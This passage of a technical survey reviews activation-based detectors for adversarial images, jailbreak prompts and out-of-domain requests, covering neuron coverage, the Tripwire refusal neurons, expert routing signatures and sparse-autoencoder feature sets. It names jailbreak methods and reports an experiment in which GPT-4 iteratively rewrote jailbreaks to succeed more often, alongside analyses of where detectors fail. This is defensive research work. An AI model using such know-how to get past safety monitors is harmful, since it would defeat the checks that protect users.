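*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the path and the values. It builds a graph of the units whose activations exceed a threshold, with summaries of their activations and the weights that connect them. A graph neural network then classifies the image as normal or adversarial. Its AUROC was above 0.96 for each of six attacks on CIFAR-10 when the training and test images came from the same attack. However, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far more than an attacker needs and probably makes them easier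 to detect. Extracting the graph took 15 to 25 milliseconds per image on a small ResNet, so recording paths no longer has to be slow.

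## Neurons and experts that fire on jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak can take any form that works, whereas an adversarial image has to stay close to a normal one. It may put a harmful request inside a story, surround it with instructions or end in a string of nonsense. Jailbreaks therefore tend to differ from ordinary prompts in length and style as well as purpose, and a detector based on a language model's unit activations may respond to the length or style instead of the harmful request.

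### When a gated neuron fires

A language model alternates between attention layers, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. In models such as Llama and Qwen, the neurons in the MLP layers are gated. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a second value u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

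SiLU resembles ReLU but gives a small negative number when g is negative, so the activation is almost never exactly zero and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running record for the token, so positive and negative activations have opposite effects. The table shows how three possible thresholds classify four activations.

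| g | u | Activation | On if above 0 | On if above 1 | On if above 1 or below −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of zero, the natural choice for ReLU, counts the negligible activation in the last row and misses the strong one in the second. The third rule counts both strong activations but gives them the same bit, even though they have opposite effects.

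Strong activations seem to matter most to a model's predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in a Qwen model to zero, and the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. The right cut-off varies between models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the increase to the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% and the largest 21.5%, though the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. Both studies left the remaining neurons at their exact values, so the results justify ignoring weak activations but not recording strong ones only as on or off.

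### Neuron coverage

An early attempt to find jailbreaks from active units adapted a measure from software testing called code coverage, the share of a program that its tests have run. Programmers use it to judge whether they have tested enough. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one input in a test set switches on. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined whether jailbreaks switch on units that ordinary prompts leave off.

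They used OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it, which are now several generations old. Their units were the entries in each attention or MLP layer's output at the last token of the prompt, rather than the gated neurons described above. The researchers counted a unit as on if its value exceeded 0.1 in OPT, 0.25 in Llama-2, 0.75 in Pythia or 50 in Gemma. They chose these thresholds by hand because activations differ greatly in scale between models.

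They first measured the coverage of 1,500 everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection, then added 500 prompts of one kind and measured the increase. If coverage rose from 50% to 55%, for example, the growth would be 10%. The table shows the average growth in the attention layers of the four models. The column for plain harmful requests is calculated from the results for each model.

| Criterion | What it measures | Paraphrases of everyday prompts | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
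|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Share of units switched on at least once | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k coverage | Share of units among the ten strongest in their layer at least once | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | Number of different patterns formed by each layer's strongest unit | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | Number of clusters formed by the layers' outputs | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
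| Neural coverage (NLC) | Spread of the activation values | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

A useful coverage criterion should respond to jailbreaks but not to paraphrases. Top-k patterns fail this test because nearly every prompt produces its own pattern, as nearly every image does in an image classifier. The average for NLC combines values that range from 5% on Llama-2 to 109% on OPT. Zhou and colleagues consider neuron coverage and top-k coverage the most reliable of the five criteria.

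With neuron coverage, the gap between jailbreaks and paraphrases was 6 to 19 percentage points in the attention layers but only 1 to 4 points in the MLP layers. The choice of threshold contributed to this difference. In Pythia, the everyday prompts had already switched on 93% of the MLP units, so few were left for the jailbreaks to switch on. The threshold doesn't fully explain the difference, because in Gemma the everyday prompts had switched on only 52%, and the jailbreaks still added just 1.5%.

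The gap was generally largest in the middle of the network, for example in blocks 5 to 21 of Llama-2's 32 (a block is one attention layer and one MLP layer). In the three larger models, the gap shrank as the model wrote its answer. The last token of the prompt was the best place to measure it, so a detector could act before the model generates anything.

### A detector that counts active units

The detector that Zhou and colleagues built from these findings counts the active units in each block's attention layer and passes the counts, 12 for OPT and 32 for Llama-2, to a small neural network. The counts don't record which units fired, so a prompt that activates units 1 to 100 in a layer gives the same count as one that activates units 101 to 200.

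The researchers trained it on 2,500 everyday prompts and 2,500 jailbreaks. They also tested it on ordinary questions from another dataset, TruthfulQA, and on three attacks left out of training. GCG adds a computed string of characters to a request, while DeepInception and Masterkey use readable text. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector classified correctly on Llama-2.

| Detector | Alpaca (normal) | TruthfulQA (normal) | JailBreakV (attack) | GCG (attack) | DeepInception (attack) | Masterkey (attack) |
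|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counts | 95.6% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 86.0% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 98.7% | 97.6% | 9.4% | 81.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PARDEN | 54.7% | 34.5% | 61.9% | 89.5% | 98.0% | 67.0% |
| Clustering | 62.8% | 0% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it catches GCG's nonsense strings but not readable jailbreaks. PARDEN uses the language model itself to detect harmful content. The clustering method compares a prompt's activations with the centres of the normal and jailbreak groups in the training data.

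The detector based on unit counts averaged 93.9% over the six collections on Llama-2, 95.2% on OPT and 91.7% on Pythia. The perplexity filter and PARDEN scored lower partly because they did not learn from the 5,000 labelled prompts. The clustering method used the same labelled prompts, but it is a crude way to use continuous activations, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare the unit counts with a dense probe. The unit-count detector also raised frequent false alarms for a detector of rare attacks, flagging 18% of the TruthfulQA questions on Pythia.

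Prompt length and style could explain much of the method's success. The jailbreaks in JailBreakV are harmful requests placed in templates, which make them longer and change their style. Plain harmful requests raised neuron coverage by 6.2%, while jailbreaks raised it by 15.2%. Repeated prompts may account for a little of this difference, because the pattern counts suggest that only about 370 of the 500 plain requests were distinct. The templates are the most obvious explanation for the rest.

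Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks bypass the neurons that make a model refuse and activate others associated with harmful behaviour. But OPT and Pythia had no safety training to bypass. Pythia still showed the largest growth in neuron coverage, at 24%, and the detector was most accurate on OPT, a tiny model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates may be responsible for the results in these models.

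One experiment links coverage to whether a jailbreak works. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite jailbreaks over five rounds, each time continuing from the version that added the most coverage. The fifth round produced 32 successful jailbreaks, compared with 12 when they chose versions at random. All of these prompts were attempted jailbreaks, so the difference between jailbreaks and everyday prompts cannot explain the result. However, longer rewrites might both cover more units and work better. The researchers neither put harmless requests into the same templates nor matched the prompts for length, which would have made the test more direct.

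### Tripwire

A detector might avoid some of these problems by reading only neurons that respond specifically to harmful requests. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects such neurons and uses them both to detect harmful requests and to make the model refuse. It treats each gated neuron's gate and second value as two separate neurons and reads both before SiLU, at the last token of the prompt.

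The selection uses 200 harmful requests, 200 everyday instructions and 200 exam questions. Let μ_h, μ_s and μ_u be a neuron's average activations on these three sets. The first step keeps the neuron only if μ_h > μ_s. The second applies Welch's t-test, which compares the difference between the averages with the variation within each set:

t = (μ_h − μ_s) / √(s_h²/n_h + s_s²/n_s).

Here s_h and s_s are the standard deviations and n_h and n_s the numbers of prompts. The test gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the neuron responded equally to both sets. Qwen2.5-7B has about 1.06 million neurons by this count, so accepting every neuron with a p-value below 0.05 could admit about 53,000 by chance. Tripwire instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05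 · k/m, and accepts the first k neurons. Under the procedure's assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted neurons are false discoveries on average.

The third step removes neurons that also respond to harmless exam questions. It calculates

ρ = (μ_u − μ_s) / (μ_h − μ_s)

and discards the neuron if ρ is above 0.5. A neuron that averages 0 on everyday instructions, 4 on harmful requests and 1 on exam questions has ρ = 0.25 and stays. If it averaged 3 on exam questions, ρ would be 0.75 and it would go. Tripwire ranks the remaining neurons by how well each one separates harmful from everyday prompts, measured by AUROC, and keeps the best 1,000 or 2,500 in the smaller models.

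The phrase "statistically certified" in the title applies only to the second step, which limits the expected share of accepted neurons whose average activation does not really differ between the two sets of prompts. This guarantee does not limit how many jailbreaks succeed. It also does not establish that a neuron responds to harm, since a neuron that responds to a difference in topic or style between the two sets would pass the same test. Zhao and colleagues note that the two sets produce different activations in almost every neuron.

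The detector is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the selected neurons' activation values into a probability, so it is a continuous detector. It learns its weights from the same 200 harmful and 200 everyday prompts. When it raises an alarm, Tripwire holds the selected neurons at their average values for harmful requests while the model writes its answer, which triggers the refusal that the model learned in safety training. Developers can instead build the fixed values into the model permanently and do without the detector.

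The researchers tested both versions with four kinds of jailbreak, and counted refusals of ordinary questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. The table shows the results with the larger selections of neurons.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, permanent | Successful attacks, with detector | Ordinary questions refused, permanent | Ordinary questions refused, with detector |
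|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 31.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

The detector prevented most of the unnecessary refusals and let through few additional attacks, so it must have caught nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is a strong result for a detector trained on only 400 prompts, none of them jailbreaks. But MT-Bench questions are easy to tell from harmful requests. A harder test would use harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, the kind that caused most of ShieldGemma's problems.

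Zhao and colleagues also compared Tripwire's statistical selection with an earlier method that trains a probe on each layer and picks the neurons with the largest weights. On Llama-3.1, without a detector, fixing 10,811 neurons chosen by the probes reduced successful attacks to 0.1% but made the model refuse half of the ordinary questions. When 1,000 of Tripwire's neurons were fixed instead, 1.1% of attacks succeeded and the model refused 8.8% of the questions. The statistical selection therefore finds neurons less involved in ordinary work. Most of them are in the middle and upper layers, peaking around layers 12 to 16 in both Llama models. In Llama-2, this peak lies within the range where Zhou and colleagues found the largest gap in neuron coverage.

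### How many jobs a neuron has

Choosing neurons one by one makes most sense if each neuron has a single function. Anthropic (2023) argued that many do not, but evidence from 2026 is more favourable to using individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computations takes no more MLP neurons than sparse autoencoder features.

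*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports preliminary studies of Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. The exact figures depend on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Raising the threshold for counting a neuron as active excludes more of these loosely related subjects, so the neuron's firing has a clearer meaning.

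A neuron can also have the same effect on the output for unrelated prompts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A detector that used this neuron as a sign of hacking would therefore also flag the Gospel prompt. The neuron promotes "John" through negative activations, so a detector that counts only positive values would miss it.

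Understanding neurons can help designers who have no labelled attacks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

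### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models produce an on-off record without any threshold. In place of each ordinary MLP layer, they have many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that chooses among them for every token. If h is the list of numbers representing the token at that layer, the router computes a probability for each expert,

p = softmax(W_r h),

where W_r is a table of learned weights and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, usually weighted by those probabilities.

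A prompt has many tokens, so a detector needs to combine their choices. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, does this with a routing signature. If A_ℓe(x) is the number of times that prompt x activates expert e in layer ℓ, the corresponding entry is

s_ℓe(x) = A_ℓe(x) / Σ_e′ A_ℓe′(x).

Each entry in a prompt's signature is one expert's share of all the choices in its layer. If a layer with four experts makes ten choices, divided 4, 4, 2 and 0, its part of the signature is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0). To compare two prompts, the method calculates the cosine similarity of their signatures in each layer and averages it over the layers. A second prompt with (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.4) in this layer would have a similarity of 0.20/0.36 = 0.56 to the first. The signature records how often each expert was active, but not the order of the choices or the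 router's probabilities.

Avinash tested this on OLMoE, which has 16 such layers with 64 experts each, so a signature has 1,024 entries. The model uses 8 experts per layer for each token. The 80 prompts included equal numbers of programming, mathematics, story and factual prompts, and the model generated 32 tokens for each. The average similarity was 0.84 between prompts from the same category and 0.62 between prompts from different ones. The difference was largest in the deeper layers, around layer 13. A logistic regression that used only the signatures identified the category with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

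These categories differ in vocabulary and form, so a classifier that counted words might also separate them. Harmful and harmless requests can be much more alike. For example, requests for malware and for a sorting program are both programming tasks, so a signature that identifies the task may not distinguish them.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) measured how often each expert was the router's first choice over the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In GPT-OSS 20B and OLMoE, the router chose most experts about equally often for both sets, but it chose a few considerably more often for one set than the other. Earlier researchers had called such experts "safety experts". In Mixtral, the differences were not comparably concentrated in a few experts.

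However, the first choice is only one of several experts that process a token. In GPT-OSS, the router's four chosen experts together had 15% of the probability, hardly more than the 12.5% that four of 32 experts would have if all were equally likely. The first choice had 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so a small change in the input could easily change their order. Marbut and colleagues therefore repeated the count with all the chosen experts. The table shows the entropy of the differences, which is higher when the differences are spread over more experts.

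| Model | Experts used per layer | Entropy, first choice only | Entropy, all chosen experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4 of 32 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, much of the apparent concentration in a few experts came from counting only the router's first-choice expert. A detector that monitors a handful of "safety experts" would therefore have a weak basis. One that uses the whole routing signature might still work by adding up many small differences. But neither study tested whether routing can identify a harmful prompt. Avinash's prompts included no category of harmful requests, and Marbut and colleagues compared average routing frequencies without trying to classify individual prompts.

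## Sparse feature sets for detecting out-of-domain inputs

A company may deploy a language model for a single job, such as answering questions about bank accounts, and want it to decline or redirect all other requests. These other requests are called out-of-domain. They are OOD inputs judged against examples of the permitted job instead of the model's training data. Elias Shaheen and Avi Mendelson's *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* presents a detector for such requests that learns only from in-domain examples. It reads which SAE features are on in each layer and records which features in one layer tend to accompany which features in the next, whereas the nearest-pattern search on neurons compares whole patterns.

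### Ten features per layer

Shaheen and Mendelson used the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. A separate SAE after each layer converts each token's activations into values for about 16,000 features. For each layer, the detector averages each feature's value over all the tokens and discards features that are very common in general text. It then records which ten of the remaining features have the highest averages, but not the averages themselves.

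A single relevant word can put a feature into the set. For example, a feature with the values 0, 9 and 0 on a three-token text averages 3, so it ranks above a feature with the value 2 on every token. Larger sets worked slightly less well on news articles, where the AUROC fell from 0.928 with ten features to 0.908 with 128.

Feature sets for texts on the same topic are most similar in the middle layers. In late layers, the sets depend more on the individual text.

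### Scoring the moves between layers

The simplest version of the detector lists every feature that occurs in the in-domain texts at each layer, then checks how many of a new text's features are on the list. Its AUROC was 0.845, averaged over 12 pairs of in-domain and out-of-domain data. Listing pairs of features from consecutive layers instead raised the AUROC to 0.916, and listing triples from three consecutive layers gave 0.913.

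The improvement may come from using pairs of features rather than from the moves between layers. A list of pairs fills up more slowly than a list of single features, which soon accepts almost everything. Pairs of features from the same layer might therefore work just as well, but Shaheen and Mendelson do not report testing this.

The default version of the detector also counts how often each pair occurs. Let C_ℓ(i, j) be the number of in-domain texts in which feature i is on in layer ℓ−1 and feature j is on in layer ℓ. The transition probability is

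p_ℓ(j | i) = (C_ℓ(i, j) + α) / (N_ℓ(i) + αD),

where N_ℓ(i) is the sum of C_ℓ(i, j) over all j, D is the number of features, and α is a constant that keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. A text has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs between two neighbouring layers, and its anomaly score for that step is

a_ℓ(x) = −(1/100) Σ log p_ℓ(j | i), summed over those pairs.

The final score is the average over all steps, and a high score means that the moves are unusual.

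In a small example, each layer has four features, two of which are on at a time, and α = 1. Two in-domain texts turn on features 1 and 2 in one layer and features 5 and 6 in the next. A third text turns on features 1 and 3, then 5 and 7. The table shows the counts, with the resulting probabilities in brackets.

| From | To 5 | To 6 | To 7 | To 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (0.40) | 2 (0.30) | 1 (0.20) | 0 (0.10) |
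| 2 | 2 (0.375) | 2 (0.375) | 0 (0.125) | 0 (0.125) |
| 3 | 1 (0.33) | 0 (0.17) | 1 (0.33) | 0 (0.17) |

A new text that moves from {1, 2} to {5, 6} has the probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.375 and 0.375, which give a score of 1.02. A text that moves from {2, 3} to {6, 7} scores 1.49. All four of its features occurred in the in-domain texts, so checking each feature separately would not flag it, but two of its four pairs are new.

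The formula oddly makes an entirely new feature look less suspicious than a familiar one with an unfamiliar successor. Feature 4 never occurred, so each of its transitions has a probability of 1/4, while the unseen move from feature 1 to feature 8 has a probability of 0.10. The difference persists with 16,000 features, but it is small.

More complex ways of scoring the sequence did not help. On news topics, the transition table averaged an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.910 for a recurrent neural network and 0.912 for hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), an algorithm that learns sequences of sparse binary patterns.

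### Similar and clearly different texts

Shaheen and Mendelson compared the detector with a likelihood ratio, which requires a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on in-domain text. A text is probably in-domain if the fine-tuned copy gives it a much higher probability than the original does. The table shows the AUROC of both methods. An intent is the kind of task a user asks for, such as booking a restaurant.

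| In-domain texts | Out-of-domain texts | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news topic | Three other news topics | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Requests with 5 intents | Requests with 2 other intents | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Requests with 150 intents | Requests outside them | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
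| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The transition detector was clearly better on news, where articles are similar in style and differ mainly in topic. The likelihood ratio separated newsgroup posts from film reviews almost perfectly, probably because the fine-tuned copy also learns the style and format of the in-domain texts. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of film reviews, the transition detector with the 2B model wrongly flagged 62% of newsgroup posts, while the likelihood ratio flagged less than 1%.

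Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the weak result on 150 intents to features that are too coarse to distinguish them. The breadth of the in-domain data may also contribute. It ranges from banking queries to mechanical instructions, which may fill the table with so many transitions that few still look unusual. The larger model did better on this test but worse on news and on the five intents, so increasing model size does not reliably help.

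Some errors on news reflect unclear categories. A detector trained on business news accepted an article about a computer maker's quarterly loss, though the dataset classifies the article as science and technology. Shaheen and Mendelson argue that such articles also have business-like feature transitions. Their examples are weak evidence for this because they chose the pairs with the highest −log p. Those pairs raise the anomaly score, so they can't explain why it was low.

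Shaheen and Mendelson also tested whether the SAE is necessary by keeping the 32 strongest raw activations in each layer as bits. With the HTM scorer, the average AUROC on news was 0.753, compared with 0.912 for SAE features. The size of the sets does not explain the gap, since HTM still reached 0.906 with 32 SAE features. SAE features therefore work much better as bits than raw activations do. But they ran no test that kept the features' strengths, so their results don't show how much discarding the strengths hurts detection. Researchers have made that comparison for classifiers trained on labelled data, testing them with binary features and with the original values.

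### How many features are on and how strongly

A set that always has ten members also doesn't show how many features a text activates. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that this number rises for unfamiliar text. They trained a small language model on children's stories without typos, then added typos to new stories. When every word had a typo, the stories activated nearly 30% more features in the sixth of the model's eight layers. The increase was roughly proportional to the share of words with typos.

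This count requires an SAE that lets the number of active features vary, so it does not work with a TopK SAE. Its advantage is that it does not depend on what any one feature means. SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different features, but Suresh and colleagues found that their measures stayed stable across these SAEs.

They combine the features with the SAE's reconstruction error in an energy score, which is unrelated to the energy score for classifiers:

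F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations x, s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is on in the training data. A feature that is on 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, while one that is on half the time has a weight of 0. The average score rose from 528 for clean stories to 569 when half the words had typos.

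Suresh and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks activated more features in Llama 3.1 8B than unsuccessful ones. They did not compare jailbreaks with ordinary prompts, so this does not show that the number of active features can be used to detect jailbreaks in normal traffic.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) detect unsafe prompts by comparing them with clusters of safe prompts that have similar feature values. They select the features that are on most often across all the safe prompts, then use the strength of those features to score a new prompt. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the prompt's values and the nearest cluster's averages for the selected features.

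Shaheen and Mendelson remove features that are common in general text, while Chen and colleagues keep those that are common in safe prompts. Both choices can make sense, because the presence of a very common feature is weak evidence about the topic, but how strongly the feature fires may still be informative.

On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the sparse-feature method had an AUROC between 0.856 and 0.937. The Mahalanobis distance, also fitted only to safe prompts, scored between 0.843 and 0.914. It was better on Gemma 4 (0.901 against 0.856) and worse on GPT-OSS 20B (0.843 against 0.900). A dense probe trained on labelled safe and unsafe prompts scored between 0.972 and 0.993 on the same models, so labels mattered more than the choice between the two unsupervised methods.

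### SAID and class activation profiles

Two image detectors from 2026 compare a new image's feature strengths with the average strengths for the predicted class. One is SAID, which Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) present in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It trains a TopK SAE on each of four layers of an image classifier. For each layer l, it calculates the cosine similarity between the image's feature values z_l and the class average μ_l,

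s_l = (z_l · μ_l) / (‖z_l‖ ‖μ_l‖),

and averages the results over the layers. A low average indicates an OOD image.

The other detector uses class activation profiles, which Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) introduce in *Sparsity as a Key*. A profile is the list of a class's average feature values at the vector in which a vision transformer summarises the whole image. The SAE has 7,680 features, 128 of which are on for any image. The detector considers only the 15% of features with the highest averages for the predicted class. It divides the image's values by their sum to get proportions Pᵢ, does the same for the profile to get Qᵢ, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

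Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ).

The divergence is zero if the proportions match exactly and grows as they differ. The following example uses a class with four features.

| | Feature values | Cosine similarity | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class average | 10, 6, 3, 1 | | |
| Image A | 11, 5, 3, 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Image B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

Both images have all four features on, so an on-off detector could not tell them apart. Image B stands out because its proportions are wrong. Its low overall strength does not matter, since multiplying all its values by five would leave both scores unchanged.

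Oh and colleagues argue that real OOD images resemble image B. They found that OOD images activate the important features of the wrongly predicted class and hardly activate those of unrelated classes. However, their average profile is weaker and flatter than that of normal images.

This evidence consists of averages over many images, which can be misleading. The average would also be flat if each OOD image strongly activated a different few of the class's features, even though no single image had a flat profile. The divergence cannot distinguish these cases, because it also changes when different features are active. A direct test would compare only images with the same active features.

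The table compares both detectors with two versions of the Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B/16 and the same five collections of OOD images. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. The figures for SAID and the scaled Mahalanobis distance are averages calculated from the results for each collection.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
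| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.876 | 43.4% |
| Class activation profiles | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance on vectors scaled to length one | 0.887 | 39.5% |
| SAID | 0.889 | 38.8% |

Class activation profiles had the lowest FPR95 in Oh and colleagues' main comparison, which did not include the scaled Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, their FPR95 was 45.4%, worse than the best competing method's 40.2%.

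Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on three further collections, of digits, clothing and medical images. On ViT-B/16, SAID averaged an AUROC of 0.924 and an FPR95 of 26.4% across all eight collections, compared with 0.894 and 33.9% for the best rival. Most of this lead came from images very unlike the training data. On the two collections most similar to ImageNet, SAID was about level with the relative Mahalanobis distance. On ResNet-50, SAID's average AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.893 for the best rival, but the rival's FPR95 was slightly better (29.3% against 30.5%).

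Part of SAID's advantage comes from using several layers. Different kinds of image stand out at different depths. Photographs of textures, for example, were easiest to detect in earlier layers. When Karmacharya and colleagues gave a nearest-neighbour detector the additional layers, it improved more than SAID did. They did not test SAID with every active feature set to one, which would have shown how much the proportions contribute.

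SAID's features can help explain a warning. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe what each feature responds to, then judge whether the descriptions of an image's strongest features matched the image. The descriptions matched normal images more often than OOD images, especially in later layers. SAID does not use these descriptions in its score.

Shin and Kim, who helped develop class activation profiles, later concluded that OOD images similar to the training classes activate class features much as normal images do. Their follow-up method calculates a Mahalanobis distance along the directions of the 16 features with the highest averages for each class. It puts this distance and another detector's score on the same scale, then adds the distance to the score at half weight. This raised the AUROC for similar OOD images in all 126 combinations of detector and classifier that they tested.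 On ViT-B/16, for example, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC rose from 0.739 to 0.786. Sixteen randomly chosen features gave essentially no improvement, so the gain depends on which features are used.

### Feature sets change when inputs are combined

A stored set of features is most useful if a small addition to the input leaves most of the set in place. One might expect the features for "yellow shovel" to be roughly those for "shovel" plus those for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this. They put a noun into the sentence "This is a …", added up to five adjectives, and recorded which features were on at the noun. The share of features lost after k adjectives is

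R = |F₀ \ F_k| / |F₀|,

where F₀ is the set for the noun alone, F_k is the set after k adjectives, and F₀ \ F_k contains the features in F₀ that are missing from F_k.

Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's features, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. If 40 of 100 features switch off and 40 new ones switch on, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets is 60/140, or 0.43, even though both phrases describe a shovel.

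Bolik and colleagues also built artificial activations by adding up known directions, one per concept. When an SAE was wide enough, the set of active features for two concepts together was close to the union of their separate sets, as expected. The losses in real language models therefore suggest that the models don't combine concepts by simple addition, or that SAEs fail to recover how the models combine them.

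Of the lost features that had been active earlier in the network, about 80% had values near zero at the noun before the SAE's activation function was applied, and only a few had strongly negative values. Most had therefore faded rather than being pushed far below zero. These values do not show how strong the features were before the adjective was added, so it is unclear how many of the changes were small moves across a threshold.

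A TopK SAE cannot preserve the union once it reaches its limit, because each new feature must displace an old one. Shaheen and Mendelson's sets of ten have the same limitation. Their pairs are even more sensitive, because a pair remains only if both of its features do. If 40% of the features in each layer changed independently, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pairs would remain. The score would rise less if the new pairs were also common in the in-domain texts, so the examples need to include many phrasings of the same request.

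Bolik and colleagues measured features at a single noun and did not test a detector. Shaheen and Mendelson average over a whole text, so one adjective should matter less in a news article than in a short request. Bolik and colleagues also compared 30,000 short passages and found that feature sets kept enough information to identify related texts. They matched each token with the most similar token in the other passage, because combining all the tokens' features into one set would have made the sets too large to distinguish the passages.

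## On-off sparse features compared with dense probes

Shaheen and Mendelson's detector records which SAE features fire but not how strongly. The best evidence of what is lost by ignoring strength comes from classifiers trained on labelled texts. A developer who replaces a dense probe with a classifier of on-off features changes the inputs from raw activations to SAE features (dense to sparse) and from strengths to bits (graded to binary). Many studies also change how many of a text's tokens the classifier reads, so a difference in accuracy can have three causes.

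### Summing and then binarising

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, made all three changes together. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, including a 9-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, and SAEs already available for these models. Their method adds up each feature's values over all the tokens of a text and turns the total into a bit:

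F_i = Σ_t f_i(t), and bit i is 1 if F_i > 1 and 0 otherwise.

Here f_i(t) is the value of feature i on token t. A logistic regression then classifies the text from the bits. Max-pooling, an alternative to summing, keeps each feature's largest value across all tokens. The table applies both methods to invented values for a three-token text.

| Values on the tokens | Sum | Largest | Bit from the sum | Bit from the largest |
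|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 6, 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

A feature that fires strongly once gets the same bit as one that fires strongly throughout the text. A feature that fires weakly can also turn its bit on by firing repeatedly, as in the first row, so longer texts tend to have more bits on.

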